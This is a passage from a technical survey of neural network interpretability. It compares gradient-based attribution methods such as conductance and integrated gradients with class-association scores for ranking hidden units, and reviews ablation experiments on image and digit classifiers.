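The output rises from 0 to 1 as $a$ goes from 0 to 1, and then saturates, meaning it stays at 1. At $a = 2$ the gradient is zero, so activation times gradient is also zero. But ablating the unit would lower the output from 1 to 0.

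*How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) points out that the product can also be too large. For the function $\text{ReLU}(a - 1)$ at $a = 1.1$, the output is 0.1, so ablation can lower it by at most 0.1. But the gradient is 1, so the estimated drop is $1 \times 1.1 = 1.1$.

Probabilities also saturate, which is a reason to use logits as the class output. The gradient of a class probability $p$ with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but only about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. If we average gradients of the probability over many dog photographs, a photograph with $p = 0.5$ therefore has about 25 times the weight of one with $p = 0.99$.

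### Integrated gradients and conductance

One remedy for saturation is to average the gradient over a path instead of taking it at one point. Integrated gradients does this for pixels. It starts from a baseline image $x'$, often all black, and moves in a straight line to the actual image $x$. If $F$ is the class output and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the path covered so far, the attribution of pixel $k$ is

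$$IG_k = (x_k - x'_k)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_k}\, d\alpha$$

The attribution is the change in the pixel times the average gradient along the path. In the saturating example, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the full effect.

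Dhamdhere and colleagues extended the method to hidden units. A pixel can affect the output only through the units of a given layer, provided no connection skips that layer. The chain rule then splits the pixel's gradient into one term per unit:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_k} = \sum_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial x_k}$$

The conductance of unit $i$ keeps only that unit's term and adds it up over all the pixels:

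$$\text{Cond}_i = \sum_k (x_k - x'_k)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial x_k}\, d\alpha$$

As written, the formula requires the gradient of every unit with respect to every pixel. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that their implementation scaled badly and limited one of their experiments to 100 images. Shrikumar and colleagues then showed that most of this work is unnecessary. The difference $x_k - x'_k$ is the rate at which pixel $k$ changes along the path. By the chain rule, multiplying it by $\partial a_i / \partial x_k$ and summing over the pixels gives the rate at which the unit's activation changes:

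$$\text{Cond}_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}\frac{d a_i}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

The pixels have dropped out. To compute the integral approximately, we run $n$ images along the path through the network. At each step $s$ we multiply the gradient by the change in activation since the previous step, and then add up the products:

$$\text{Cond}_i \approx \sum_{s=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F(x^{(s)})}{\partial a_i}\left(a_i(x^{(s)}) - a_i(x^{(s-1)})\right)$$

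Suppose a unit's activation rises from 0 to 3 in three steps of 1, and the gradients after those steps are 2, 1 and 0. Its conductance is about 2 + 1 + 0 = 3. Activation times gradient on the final image is 3 × 0 = 0.

Conductance also has a property called completeness, which means that the conductances of all units in a layer add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. This holds because the terms inside the integral add up to the total rate of change of $F$. If the dog logit is 8 on the photograph and 1 on the black image, the conductances in the layer add up to 7. Activation times gradient does not have this property, and neither does an earlier score called internal influence, which averages the gradient along the path but does not multiply it by the change in activation. Internal influence can even have the wrong sign. If a unit falls from 0 to −1 and the output also falls by 1, internal influence is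 +1 and conductance is −1.

Completeness applies to the whole layer, though, and a single unit's conductance need not match the effect of ablating it. Suppose two units rise together from 0 to 1, and their sum goes into the saturating function above. The output reaches 1 halfway along the path, and each unit has a conductance of 0.5. Ablating either unit alone changes nothing, because the other keeps the output at 1, but ablating both lowers it to 0. Activation times gradient is 0 for both units.

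Conductance can also be nonzero for a unit whose activation is zero on the actual image. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) note in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that a hidden unit's activation may rise and fall along the path even though every pixel changes steadily. If the activation rises from 0 to 2 with a gradient of 1 and falls back to 0 with a gradient of 3, the unit's conductance is 2 − 6 = −4, even though ablating the unit to zero on the actual image would have no effect. We could avoid this by using a straight line between the two images' hidden activations instead of between the images themselves, but the points on that line may be combinations of activations that no image produces.

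The baseline image matters here too. With a black baseline, pixels that are black in the photograph have $x_k - x'_k = 0$ and contribute nothing, which is a problem when the object itself is black, such as a blackbird. Lundstrom and colleagues list remedies that others have tried, such as averaging over a black and a white baseline or using training images as baselines.

### Relevance propagation

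Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the class output and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit divides its relevance $r_k$ among the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed to its incoming sum. If $w_{jk}$ is the weight from unit $j$ to unit $k$, the relevance of unit $j$ is

$$r_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\epsilon + \sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}}\, r_k$$

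If a later unit has a relevance of 8 and receives contributions of 3 and 1, it passes back 6 and 2. To score hidden units, we stop at their layer instead of continuing to the pixels. The constant $\epsilon$ absorbs some of the relevance when the contributions are weak or cancel out, and a large $\epsilon$ leaves only the strongest contributors.

In ReLU networks this score is closely related to activation times gradient, as Nielsen and colleagues note. The two are identical if $\epsilon$ is negligible and the units have no constant terms. At the output, both scores equal the logit, because the gradient there is 1. One layer down, the denominator equals the later unit's activation, so the two cancel, leaving $a_j$ times the sum of the weights $w_{jk}$ multiplied by the later gradients. By the chain rule, that sum is the gradient for unit $j$. The same step works in every earlier layer, so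 in this case relevance propagation also fails under saturation.

DeepLIFT, a related method, handles saturation by comparing each activation with its value on a baseline input. Its simplest rule replaces the slope of each ReLU with the ratio of the change in output to the change in input. In the saturating example, the ReLU's input goes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the ratio is 0.5 and the unit's attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass, but Shrikumar and colleagues warn that it can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function in different ways. Integrated gradients always gives the same scores for such networks.

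### From single images to an attribution matrix

All of these scores apply to one image at a time. To get a score for the class, we average over the $N_c$ images of class $c$:

$$A_{c,i} = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{x \in c} s_{c,i}(x)$$

Here $s_{c,i}(x)$ can be any of the attribution scores. The averages form the attribution matrix, which has the same layout as the association matrix.

Positive and negative scores can cancel in the average. Suppose a unit adds 3 to the dog logit on half of the dog photographs and subtracts 3 on the other half. Its average is 0, the same as for a unit that does nothing. If we take absolute values before averaging, it scores 3, but so does a unit that lowers the dog logit by 3 on every photograph. Absolute values are useful for finding units that affect the class in either direction, but we need the signs to find units whose removal should lower the dog logit. Cancellation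 may be rare in some networks. Dhamdhere and colleagues computed conductances on about 4,000 sentences for a network that classifies reviews as positive or negative. Nearly all of its 256 filters had conductances that were either consistently positive or consistently negative.

A unit can also have a high score in every row without helping the network choose between classes. If it adds 2 to all the logits, the probabilities stay the same. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore subtract a unit's mean contribution to all the classes from its contribution to each one. The contributions to all the logits have to be computed on the same image, so averages that cover only each class's own images are not enough.

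The digit network in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* provides a current example. Its 800 labelled units feed directly into the ten logits. For each digit, the researchers ran 200 correctly classified test images through the network and averaged

$$s_{c,i} = \left|\frac{\partial \ell_c}{\partial a_i}\right| a_i$$

The result is a 10 by 800 matrix. Because the logits are weighted sums of these units, each gradient is a fixed weight. Each entry is therefore the size of the weight times the unit's mean activation on the digit, which also appears in several association scores. This discards the sign of the weight, so a unit that strongly lowers the logit for "7" on images of sevens looks the same as one that strongly raises it.

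The study used the matrix to compare ordinary networks with ones that had an additional training objective, which made the activation patterns of units with the same preferred digit more similar. Both kinds of network were about 98.5% accurate. The entropy of each row, which is higher when attribution is spread over more units, averaged 5.92 in the ordinary networks and 5.76 in the others. Assuming natural logarithms, these values correspond to attribution spread equally over about 370 and 320 units. Even for the ten digits, that is far too many units for a short list.

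The researchers also measured the cosine similarity between the rows for different digits, which is 1 when two rows have the same pattern. The mean fell from 0.46 to 0.41 with the additional objective. They interpret high similarity as a sign of shared circuits, but taking absolute values inflates it. A unit that raises the logit for "3" and lowers the one for "8" makes the two rows more alike, but would make them less alike if the values kept their signs. A second matrix, for the 32 channels of the same layer averaged over positions, had a similarity of about 0.9 in both kinds of network. This matrix used the values before the ReLU, so its similarity is not directly comparable with that of the first, but averaging over positions may well hide differences between digits that depend on where a stroke is.

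### How well the scores predicted ablation and class labels

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on GoogLeNet and on the review network. The GoogLeNet layers they examined had 5,484 channels. For each of 100 photographs, they took the ten channels with the highest conductance, ablated them one at a time, and recorded how much the logit of the predicted class fell. They then did the same with other scores. In a second experiment, they averaged each score over about 30 images per class, selected the highest-scoring channels, and trained a linear classifier on those channels alone to distinguish five classes. The accuracies below combine results from four sets of five classes, where guessing would give 20%.

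| Score | Correlation with ablation, photographs | Correlation with ablation, reviews | Accuracy with 5 channels | Accuracy with 20 channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 | 46.5% | 60.5% |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | −0.43 | 48.5% | 72.5% |
| Activation × gradient | 0.92 | 0.99 | 56.9% | 84.4% |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 | 68.9% | 87.8% |

Activation times gradient predicted ablation best. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider this partly an artefact, because ablating one unit at a time is much like measuring a gradient with a large step. But that similarity is a reason to use the simpler score if the goal is to predict the effect of ablating single units. The photograph correlations are also limited because each score was tested only on its own top ten channels, so they don't reflect any important channels that it scored low.

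Ablating channels together in order of conductance changed the prediction after 3.7 channels on average, and only three photographs needed more than ten. Ablating the top ten by internal influence changed the prediction for only five photographs. Dhamdhere and colleagues give no such figures for activation times gradient or for random channels, so the experiment does not show that conductance was better than activation times gradient, which takes less compute.

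Conductance did best in the classification experiment, especially with few channels. With five channels and five randomly chosen classes, accuracy was 88% for conductance and 68% for activation times gradient. However, the test sets had only about 20 images per class, and internal influence did slightly better than conductance on types of boat with 15 channels. The experiment also measures association more than effect, because the new classifier needs channels whose activations differ between classes, whether or not the original network used them. The activation score in this experiment is a channel's mean activation, with no comparison to other classes, so the result does not show that conductance selects better channels than an association score that compares classes.

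Shrikumar and colleagues tested whether attribution scores predict the effect of resetting many units at once. In a network for handwritten digits, they selected the 10% of units in a layer whose activations differed most from their activations on a black image, and reset them to their black-image values. They then compared the change in the output with the sum of the units' scores. In the second convolutional layer, the mean error was 255.5 for conductance with ten steps and 255.3 for the single-gradient estimate, so the extra steps brought no improvement. DeepLIFT with its default rules had an error of 145.7. Conductance took 564 seconds, compared with about 14 for the single-gradient estimate and 15 for DeepLIFT. They advise against generalising from the similar errors of conductance and the single-gradient estimate, since the latter can fail badly when units saturate.

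### Pruning by internal integrated gradients

Lundstrom and colleagues used conductance to rank units for a whole class. In ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, they averaged each unit's conductance over images of lemons and pruned units by setting them to zero. Removing the highest-ranked units first quickly reduced accuracy on lemons, both in a convolutional layer and in a layer near the output. When they removed the lowest-ranked units of the convolutional layer first, the network became very good at recognising lemons, but its median accuracy over all classes fell below what random pruning produced. One possible reason is that the pruned network labelled more images of all kinds as lemons. Accuracy on lemon photographs does not count such false alarms, and lemons are only one of 1,000 classes.

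They also adapted the score to one part of an image. If we sum over only the pixels inside a chosen patch $S$, we get the share of a unit's conductance that comes from that patch:

$$\text{Cond}_{S,i} = \sum_{k \in S} (x_k - x'_k)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial x_k}\, d\alpha$$

A unit's score for a patch and its score for the rest of the image add up to its ordinary conductance. In a photograph with two traffic lights, Lundstrom and colleagues ranked units by their score for the light on the right and pruned the top 1%. The network's confidence rose slightly, from 0.981 to 0.996, and the pixel attributions moved to the light on the left. Pruning the top 1% by ordinary conductance lowered confidence to 0.939 and scattered the attributions over the image.

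A third experiment used a network with two convolutional layers and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing in ten classes. Lundstrom and colleagues drew a box around the heel of the sneakers and averaged each unit's score for that box over all the sneaker images. They then pruned units in one of the later layers, starting with the highest-ranked. On 64 test images, the total pixel attribution inside the box initially fell while the total outside it rose, and a gap between the two persisted as pruning continued. This supports the claim that the top units linked the heel to the class output. But the ranking and the outcome both came from integrated gradients, so any flaw in the method would affect both. The experiment also did not measure whether the network became worse at recognising sneakers.

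## When the two rankings must agree and when they part

In the last hidden layer, a short equation relates association to attribution and shows what each one leaves out. Each logit is a weighted sum of that layer's activations (a linear readout), so its gradient with respect to a unit's activation is the same on every image. In earlier layers, the equation needs a correction.

### The relation for a linear readout

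Let $w_{c,i}$ be the weight from unit $i$ to the logit of class $c$, and $\beta_c$ a constant:

$$\ell_c = \beta_c + \sum_i w_{c,i}\, a_i$$

Take the unit's mean activation over all images, $\mu_i$, as the baseline. The unit's attribution on one image is then $w_{c,i}(a_i - \mu_i)$, and its average over the images of class $c$ is

$$A_{c,i} = w_{c,i}\,(\mu_{c,i} - \mu_i)$$

If class $c$ makes up a share $p_c$ of the images, the overall mean is $\mu_i = p_c\,\mu_{c,i} + (1-p_c)\,\mu_{\text{rest},i}$. Substituting this gives $\mu_{c,i} - \mu_i = (1-p_c)(\mu_{c,i} - \mu_{\text{rest},i})$. The last bracket is the difference of class means, $D_{c,i}$, so

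$$A_{c,i} = w_{c,i}\,(1-p_c)\,D_{c,i}$$

The factor $1-p_c$ is the same for every unit in a class's row, so the attribution ranking depends on the weight times the association. The association measures only how differently a unit behaves on the class, and the plain gradient, which is the weight, measures only how much the network uses the unit. If we ignore signs, the rankings by association and attribution must agree when all the weights have the same size, or when units with larger associations also have larger weights. Otherwise the two rankings can differ.

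A similar equation holds for the correlation $r$ between a unit's activation and the class label:

$$A_{c,i} = r_{c,i}\,(w_{c,i}\,\sigma_i)\sqrt{\frac{1-p_c}{p_c}}$$

Here the missing factor is $w_{c,i}\,\sigma_i$, the distance the logit moves when the activation rises by one standard deviation.

The choice between attribution methods matters much less in this layer. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues proved in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) that activation times gradient, integrated gradients, relevance propagation, DeepLIFT and ablation to zero all give the same scores when a model is linear. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) uses the same linearity to split a class's pixel attributions into one map per last-layer unit, each multiplied by that unit's weight.

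### A worked example with four units

Suppose a classifier has three equally common classes, A, B and C, and four units in its last hidden layer. The table gives each unit's mean activations, its weight to A's logit, and three scores for class A.

| Unit | Mean on A | Mean on B and on C | Weight to A | Association | Activation × gradient, zero baseline | Activation × gradient, mean baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
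| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | −1 | −4 | 0 | 2.67 |

Unit 2 ranks first by association score, unit 3 by gradient attribution with a zero baseline, and unit 4 by gradient attribution with a mean baseline. Unit 1 ranks second in all three rankings.

Unit 1 is a detector, since it is more active on A and raises A's logit. Unit 2 is an unused correlate. Its activation tracks class A more closely than any other unit's, but has no effect on A's logit. Fel, Boutin and colleagues suggest in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) that grass could play this part in photographs of St Bernards, since it may help describe the network's activations without helping the network recognise the dog.

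Unit 3 is a constant support, because it raises A's logit by the same amount on average whatever the image shows. Unit 4 is a suppressor, because it is active on images of B and C and lowers A's logit on them. Its mean-baseline attribution is positive because it is inactive on images of A, which removes its average contribution of −2.67 to the logit. A ranking by signed association would put unit 4 last, although it does more than any other unit to separate A from the rest.

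The plain gradient, which here is the weight column, also ranks unit 3 first. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference between a gradient and a contribution with two investments, one returning 1.05 dollars per dollar and the other 10. With 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 in the second, the first contributes 105,000 dollars to the final capital and the second 10,000. The gradient is higher for the second investment because it measures the return on the next dollar invested.

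### How the baseline changes the ranking

Without the constant $\beta_c$, A's mean logit is 4 + 0 + 6 + 0 = 10 on images of A and 1 + 0 + 6 − 4 = 3 on images of B or C. Its mean over all images is 5.33. The zero-baseline scores add up to 10, the full mean logit on images of A. The mean-baseline scores add up to 4.67, the amount by which that logit exceeds the overall mean. Unit 3 contributes 6 to the first total and nothing to the second.

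*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) suggests a black image as the baseline, which can give another ranking. Dhamdhere and colleagues note that, for a linear readout, a unit's conductance is its weight times the change in its activation from the baseline input. Suppose the activations for a black image are zero in units 1, 2 and 4 and 3 in unit 3. The scores for A are then 4, 0, 0 and 0, so unit 1, the detector, ranks first. Depending on the score used, any of the four units can rank first.

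The baseline does not affect how much a unit adds to the gap between A's mean logit on images of A and on all other images. This amount is $w_{c,i}\,D_{c,i}$, or 3, 0, 0 and 4 for the four units, which sums to the full gap of 10 − 3 = 7. The mean-baseline score is this amount times $1-p_c$, so it gives the same ranking. The mean is therefore the better baseline for finding the units that distinguish a class, while zero suits finding what makes up the logit.

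### Moving a logit without changing a decision

Only differences between logits affect the classifier's decisions. Suppose unit 3 has a weight of 2 to every class and a constant activation of 3, so it adds 6 to all three logits on every image. If an image of A has logits of 10, 7 and 5 for A, B and C, ablating the unit to zero lowers them to 4, 1 and −1, and A still leads B by 3. Ablating unit 3 therefore never changes a decision, even though it has the highest zero-baseline score.

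If the unit instead has a weight of 2 to A and 0 to B and C, ablating it gives 4, 7 and 5, and the classifier predicts B. The unit works like an addition to A's constant $\beta_A$. Fixing it at its mean would still change nothing, because it is always at its mean.

We can avoid crediting units that move all the logits together by attributing the difference between two logits. For A against B, the relation becomes

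$$A_{A-B,\,i} = (w_{A,i} - w_{B,i})\,(1-p_A)\,D_{A,i}$$

Shrikumar and colleagues subtract a unit's mean contribution to all the classes from its contribution to A, which compares A with all the other classes at once. A mean baseline does not replace this step. If unit 1 had a weight of 1 to every class, its mean-baseline attribution to A would still be 2, but removing the unit could not change a decision.

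The same distinction limits a result by Fel and colleagues. They scored concepts, which are weighted combinations of units, and removed them in order of importance by setting them to zero. They proved that, in the last hidden layer, activation times gradient, integrated gradients and two other methods give the order that makes the class logit fall fastest. For the four units, that order starts with the constant support, which may not influence the decision at all.

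### What ablating each unit would do

The table shows how much A's mean logit changes if we ablate one unit and leave the others alone.

| Unit | Fixed at zero, images of A | Fixed at zero, images of B or C | Fixed at its mean, images of A | Fixed at its mean, images of B or C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, detector | −4 | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| 2, unused correlate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, constant support | −6 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
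| 4, suppressor | 0 | +4 | −2.67 | +1.33 |

Fixing the suppressor at zero raises A's logit on images of B from 3 to 7. If B's logit on those images is 5 after the ablation, the classifier now labels them A. Accuracy on images of A cannot change, because the unit was already at zero there. An experimenter looking for units whose removal hurts class A and spares the others would see this removal hurt B and spare A, and might conclude that the suppressor has nothing to do with A. Fixing the unit at its mean instead moves part of the damage to images of A, because the unit is then active on them.

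Ancona and colleagues observed a similar effect with pixels. Removing pixels that counted as negative evidence for a class raised the class output.

### When training aligns weights with class means

Long training can push a network towards a state in which the two rankings have to agree. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained image classifiers from three families of networks on seven datasets with classes of equal size, and kept training them after they labelled nearly all the training images correctly. As training continued, the last-layer activations on each class moved closer to their class mean, and each class's weights became nearly proportional to its class mean minus the overall mean. Papyan and colleagues call this neural collapse.

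If $w_{c,i} = \gamma(\mu_{c,i} - \mu_i)$ for some positive constant $\gamma$, the relation becomes

$$A_{c,i} = \gamma\,(1-p_c)^2\,D_{c,i}^2$$

Attribution then grows with the square of the association, so the two rankings are the same if we ignore the sign of the association. Unused correlates and constant supports cannot exist in this state, because a unit's weight is zero exactly when its association is zero. With the activations of the four-unit example and $\gamma = 0.5$, the weights would be 1, 1.67, 0 and −1.33, and the attributions 2, 5.56, 0 and 3.56. Unit 2 would come first in both rankings and the suppressor second.

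Networks in practical use may fall short of this state. Papyan and colleagues trained for 300 or 350 passes through the data without altering the images, and they measured the collapse on those same images. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) points out that standard training does not enforce the collapse. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) notes that activations still vary substantially within classes on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. That variation does not affect the equation, which uses only the means. Unequal class sizes are a more direct problem. *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* (2026) finds that when class sizes differ, a class's weights need not line up with its mean, so we should expect the rankings to agree less for networks trained on a few common classes and many rare ones.

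### Units with no association that improve accuracy

In statistics, a "suppressor variable" is a variable that has no association with the target but improves a prediction by cancelling noise in another variable. Unit 4 is not a suppressor variable in this sense. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a blood marker for a disease that is equally common in both sexes, where the marker's normal level differs between them. Sex alone does not predict the disease, but a model that subtracts the normal level for each sex can predict the disease from the marker more accurately.

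A hidden unit can do the same job. Suppose a unit's activation, measured from its mean, is +1 for dogs and −1 for other images, with 2 added in bright light and 2 subtracted in dim light. A second unit is at +2 in bright light and −2 in dim light, whether or not there is a dog. Subtracting the second from the first gives +1 for every dog and −1 for every other image, so the classifier can identify every dog. If we fix the second unit at its mean, the classifier has only the first to use, and it misclassifies dogs in dim light and other images in bright light. If bright and dim light are equally common in both classes, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

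The second unit's association with dogs is zero. Its average attribution with a mean baseline is also zero, because its attribution is +2 on some dog photographs and −2 on others, and these cancel. Both scores in the equation miss the unit, while the plain gradient and ablation find it. Taking absolute values before averaging would also find it, but the equation does not hold for scores computed that way.

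Researchers disagree about whether a score should find such a unit. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) analysed a classifier with two input features and correlated noise. They showed that the gradient, removing the feature and randomly shuffling its values all give importance to a feature with no association with the class, whereas the covariance between each feature and the model's output gives it none. They count the first three results as errors because they define an important feature as one statistically associated with the target. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) adds that a method that cannot tell such features from associated ones cannot settle questions about confounding.

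Their definition makes sense for a doctor who wants to learn about a disease from a model. It suits the present question less well, because a unit whose removal cuts accuracy to 50% matters to the network. The 2021 paper itself separates influence on a model's decision from association with the target. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) points out that the direction of a linear model's weights depends largely on the noise the model must cancel. In a search for class units, a large weight may therefore mark a unit that cancels noise from other units and carries no information about the class.

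### Duplicate and correlated units

The equation still holds when several units carry the same information, but the weights become partly arbitrary. Suppose we replace the detector with two identical copies. The network computes the same logits whether the copies have weights of 0.5 and 0.5 or 1 and 0. Each copy's association is 3 in both cases, but the mean-baseline attributions are 1 and 1 in the first case and 2 and 0 in the second. An unused correlate may therefore be an exact duplicate of a unit that the network uses.

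*Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) describes the same problem in brain research, where linear models predict what a person sees from activity in many small volumes of brain tissue. A volume may get a weight of zero because others already provide the same information, especially if the fitting method penalises large weights. Penalties on squared weights tend instead to spread the weight evenly across volumes that carry the same information. Ten copies of the detector would then each have a weight of 0.1 and an attribution of 0.2. Each could rank low by attribution, even though together they matter as much as the original unit. Adding up the group's attributions solves this if we know which units belong to it.

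Correlated units can also have large weights of opposite sign. For example, if two copies of the detector have weights of 5 and −4, their attributions are 10 and −8, which add up to the original 2. Fixing the first copy at zero lowers A's logit on images of A by 20, but fixing both lowers it by only 4, so an experiment on one unit greatly exaggerates the pair's importance.

### What changes in earlier layers

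In an earlier layer, the gradient $g_{c,i}$ differs between images. If $\bar g_{c,i}$ is its mean over the images of class $c$, the average attribution with a mean baseline is

$$A_{c,i} = \bar g_{c,i}\,(1-p_c)\,D_{c,i} + \text{Cov}_c(g_{c,i}, a_i)$$

The first term is the earlier relation, with the mean gradient replacing the weight. The second is the covariance between gradient and activation within the class. Suppose a unit has a mean activation of 2 on every class. On half the images in class A, its activation is 4 and its gradient is 1. On the other half, its activation is 0 and its gradient is −1. The association and the mean gradient are both zero, but the average attribution is 2.

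Saturation can shrink the first term and make a detector look like an unused correlate.

Measurements on ResNet-50, an image classifier, suggest that the simple relation is a better guide in layers closer to the output. Fel and colleagues scored concepts at several depths and found that in later blocks the scores better predicted the effect of removing a concept. Melander and colleagues found that a channel's positive and negative contributions tend to be large together in early layers and are less closely related in later ones. The labels "detector" and "suppressor" therefore fit late channels better, since an early channel may act as both on the same image.

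One could also build a network in which every unit has a direct connection to the logits. In *NeuroView*, Barberan, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2021) fed squashed versions of all the units' activations into a single linear classifier and trained the whole network from scratch. On ten kinds of scene, a ResNet-18 built this way was 93.1% accurate, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary one. They then added up the weights of units that respond to the same concept. Of all the concepts, sky had the most negative total for "ballroom" and the most positive for "barn".

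These totals contain only weights. They do not measure how much more active the sky units are on one class than on another, so they are not enough to identify suppressors and detectors. An early unit also affects the logit through later units that connect to the same classifier. Its weight covers only the direct route, while ablation would measure the combined effect of all the routes.

### Predictions for ablation experiments

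If unused correlates are common, removing the units with the highest association scores should often have little effect, and attribution should predict changes in the logits better than association does. This advantage should be smallest in the last layer of networks close to neural collapse. Constant supports should matter when an experimenter fixes units at zero, and much less when units are fixed at their mean. Removing suppressors should cause false alarms on other classes, so an experiment that reports only target accuracy will tend to miss them.

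If removing a unit changes nothing, the unit could be correlated with the class but unused by the network, or it could be one of several redundant units. An experimenter can distinguish these cases by removing the unit together with others associated with the class. Removing a redundant unit changes the output once its duplicates are gone, while removing an unused unit with no route to the logits has no effect, whichever other units are removed with it.

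## Experiments that remove single units or change selectivity in training

Researchers have long tested the prediction that removing units closely associated with a class often does little damage. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues found almost no relation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it, and suggested that selective units might even be harmful. Another group replied within months that the result depends on whether one counts errors across all classes or for each class separately.

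### Selectivity and overall loss

Morcos and colleagues used a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. They set one unit at a time to zero and recorded the change in test loss, an error measure that rises as the network gives the correct class a lower probability. They compared this change with the unit's selectivity index.

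In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095, and many highly selective units did very little damage when removed. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so removing a more selective channel tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, removing selective channels did no more damage than removing others. Mutual information predicted damage no better than selectivity did.

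The negative correlation on CIFAR-10 came mostly from the early layers, and later layers showed no relation. Depth probably explains part of it, because selectivity rose with depth while removing channels did more damage in early layers. These two trends are enough to produce a negative correlation when all layers are pooled.

When Morcos and colleagues removed channels cumulatively from CIFAR-10 networks, fixing them at their mean activations did much more damage than fixing them at zero. We would expect the opposite if most of the damage came from removing constant supports, because fixing those at their means does less damage. One possible reason for the result is that many channels are inactive on most images. If a channel has an activation of 10 on one image in ten and zero on the rest, its mean is 1. Fixing it at zero changes its activation on a tenth of the images, but fixing it at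 1 changes it on all of them.

Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective units may mislead researchers about how a network works. They added that they had measured selectivity only for classes, so the result might not apply to units selective for simpler features.

However, test loss is an average over all images, so it can hide severe damage to a single class. If a network with 1,000 equally common classes stopped recognising one of them, its overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points.

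### Small overall losses and large class losses

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured the damage to each class separately. They trained AlexNet and ResNet18 on ImageNet and on Places, a set of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, then removed units one at a time by setting their weights and biases to zero.

One unit in AlexNet's last convolutional layer responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy on Places from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Averaged over all 365 classes, those two drops come to about 0.1 points, or about half of the overall loss. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points.

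More than half of the units in the same layer lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points when removed, but no single removal in the three layers examined lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point. Each removal also slightly raised accuracy on a few classes, but Zhou and colleagues found no meaningful pattern among those classes.

Picking the worst-hit of 365 classes exaggerates the damage, because some class will do badly by chance. If removing a unit changed the result on 5% of images at random, turning as many wrong answers right as right answers wrong, the worst-hit class would still lose about 5 points with 200 test images per class, as in Places. Chance cannot easily explain losses of 15 or 50 points. Zhou and colleagues also tried removing random directions, which are random weighted combinations of all the units in a layer. Removing a unit usually did more damage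 to its worst-hit class than removing a random direction did, so picking the worst-hit class does not fully explain the losses.

They then repeated the comparison with selectivity. Removing selective units reduced overall accuracy less than removing unselective ones, in line with the earlier result, but it did more damage to the worst-hit class. To see how both can be true, suppose a network has 100 equally common classes. Removing a selective unit lowers accuracy on one class by 40 points and leaves the others unchanged, while removing an unselective unit lowers accuracy on every class by 1 point. Overall accuracy then falls by only 0.4 points when the selective unit is removed, compared with 1 point for the unselective unit.

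Most of the dispute therefore depends on how damage is measured. Class accuracy is the relevant measure for finding the units that belong to a class, and by that measure selectivity is informative about a unit's importance. The sum of the absolute values of a unit's incoming weights predicted both kinds of damage.

A high selectivity index does not guarantee that removing a unit will hurt its preferred class most, though. Zhou and colleagues fitted a simple model to predict which class would lose the most accuracy when they removed a unit. They trained it on units from three copies of AlexNet and tested it on units from two others. The model predicted the right class for 38.1% of units when given each unit's selectivity for every class, and for 38.3% when given the correlation between the unit's activation and each class's predicted probability. This correlation is not a pure association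 score, because the predicted probability depends on the later layers.

The model was right for 38% of units, far more than the roughly 0.3% expected from guessing at random among 365 classes. Some of its errors may be near misses. For the bed unit, for example, "bedroom" would count as wrong because youth hostels lost more.

These tests also start from a unit and measure which class it affects most, like reading the association matrix by column. They don't show whether removing the units with the highest scores in the dog row lowers accuracy on dogs more than removing other units does.

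### Class effects and redundancy in a small network

In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) removed each of the 20 units in a network's first hidden layer and examined the effect on each class. The network was small enough to study unit by unit, with two hidden layers of 20 and 10 units, and it recognised 94.6% of handwritten digits. The table shows five of the removed units.

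| Unit removed | Change in overall accuracy (points) | Main effects on single digits |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | −44.5 | 1, 4, 7 and 9 each lost more than 80 points |
| 3 | −25.4 | 5 gained 5.7 points |
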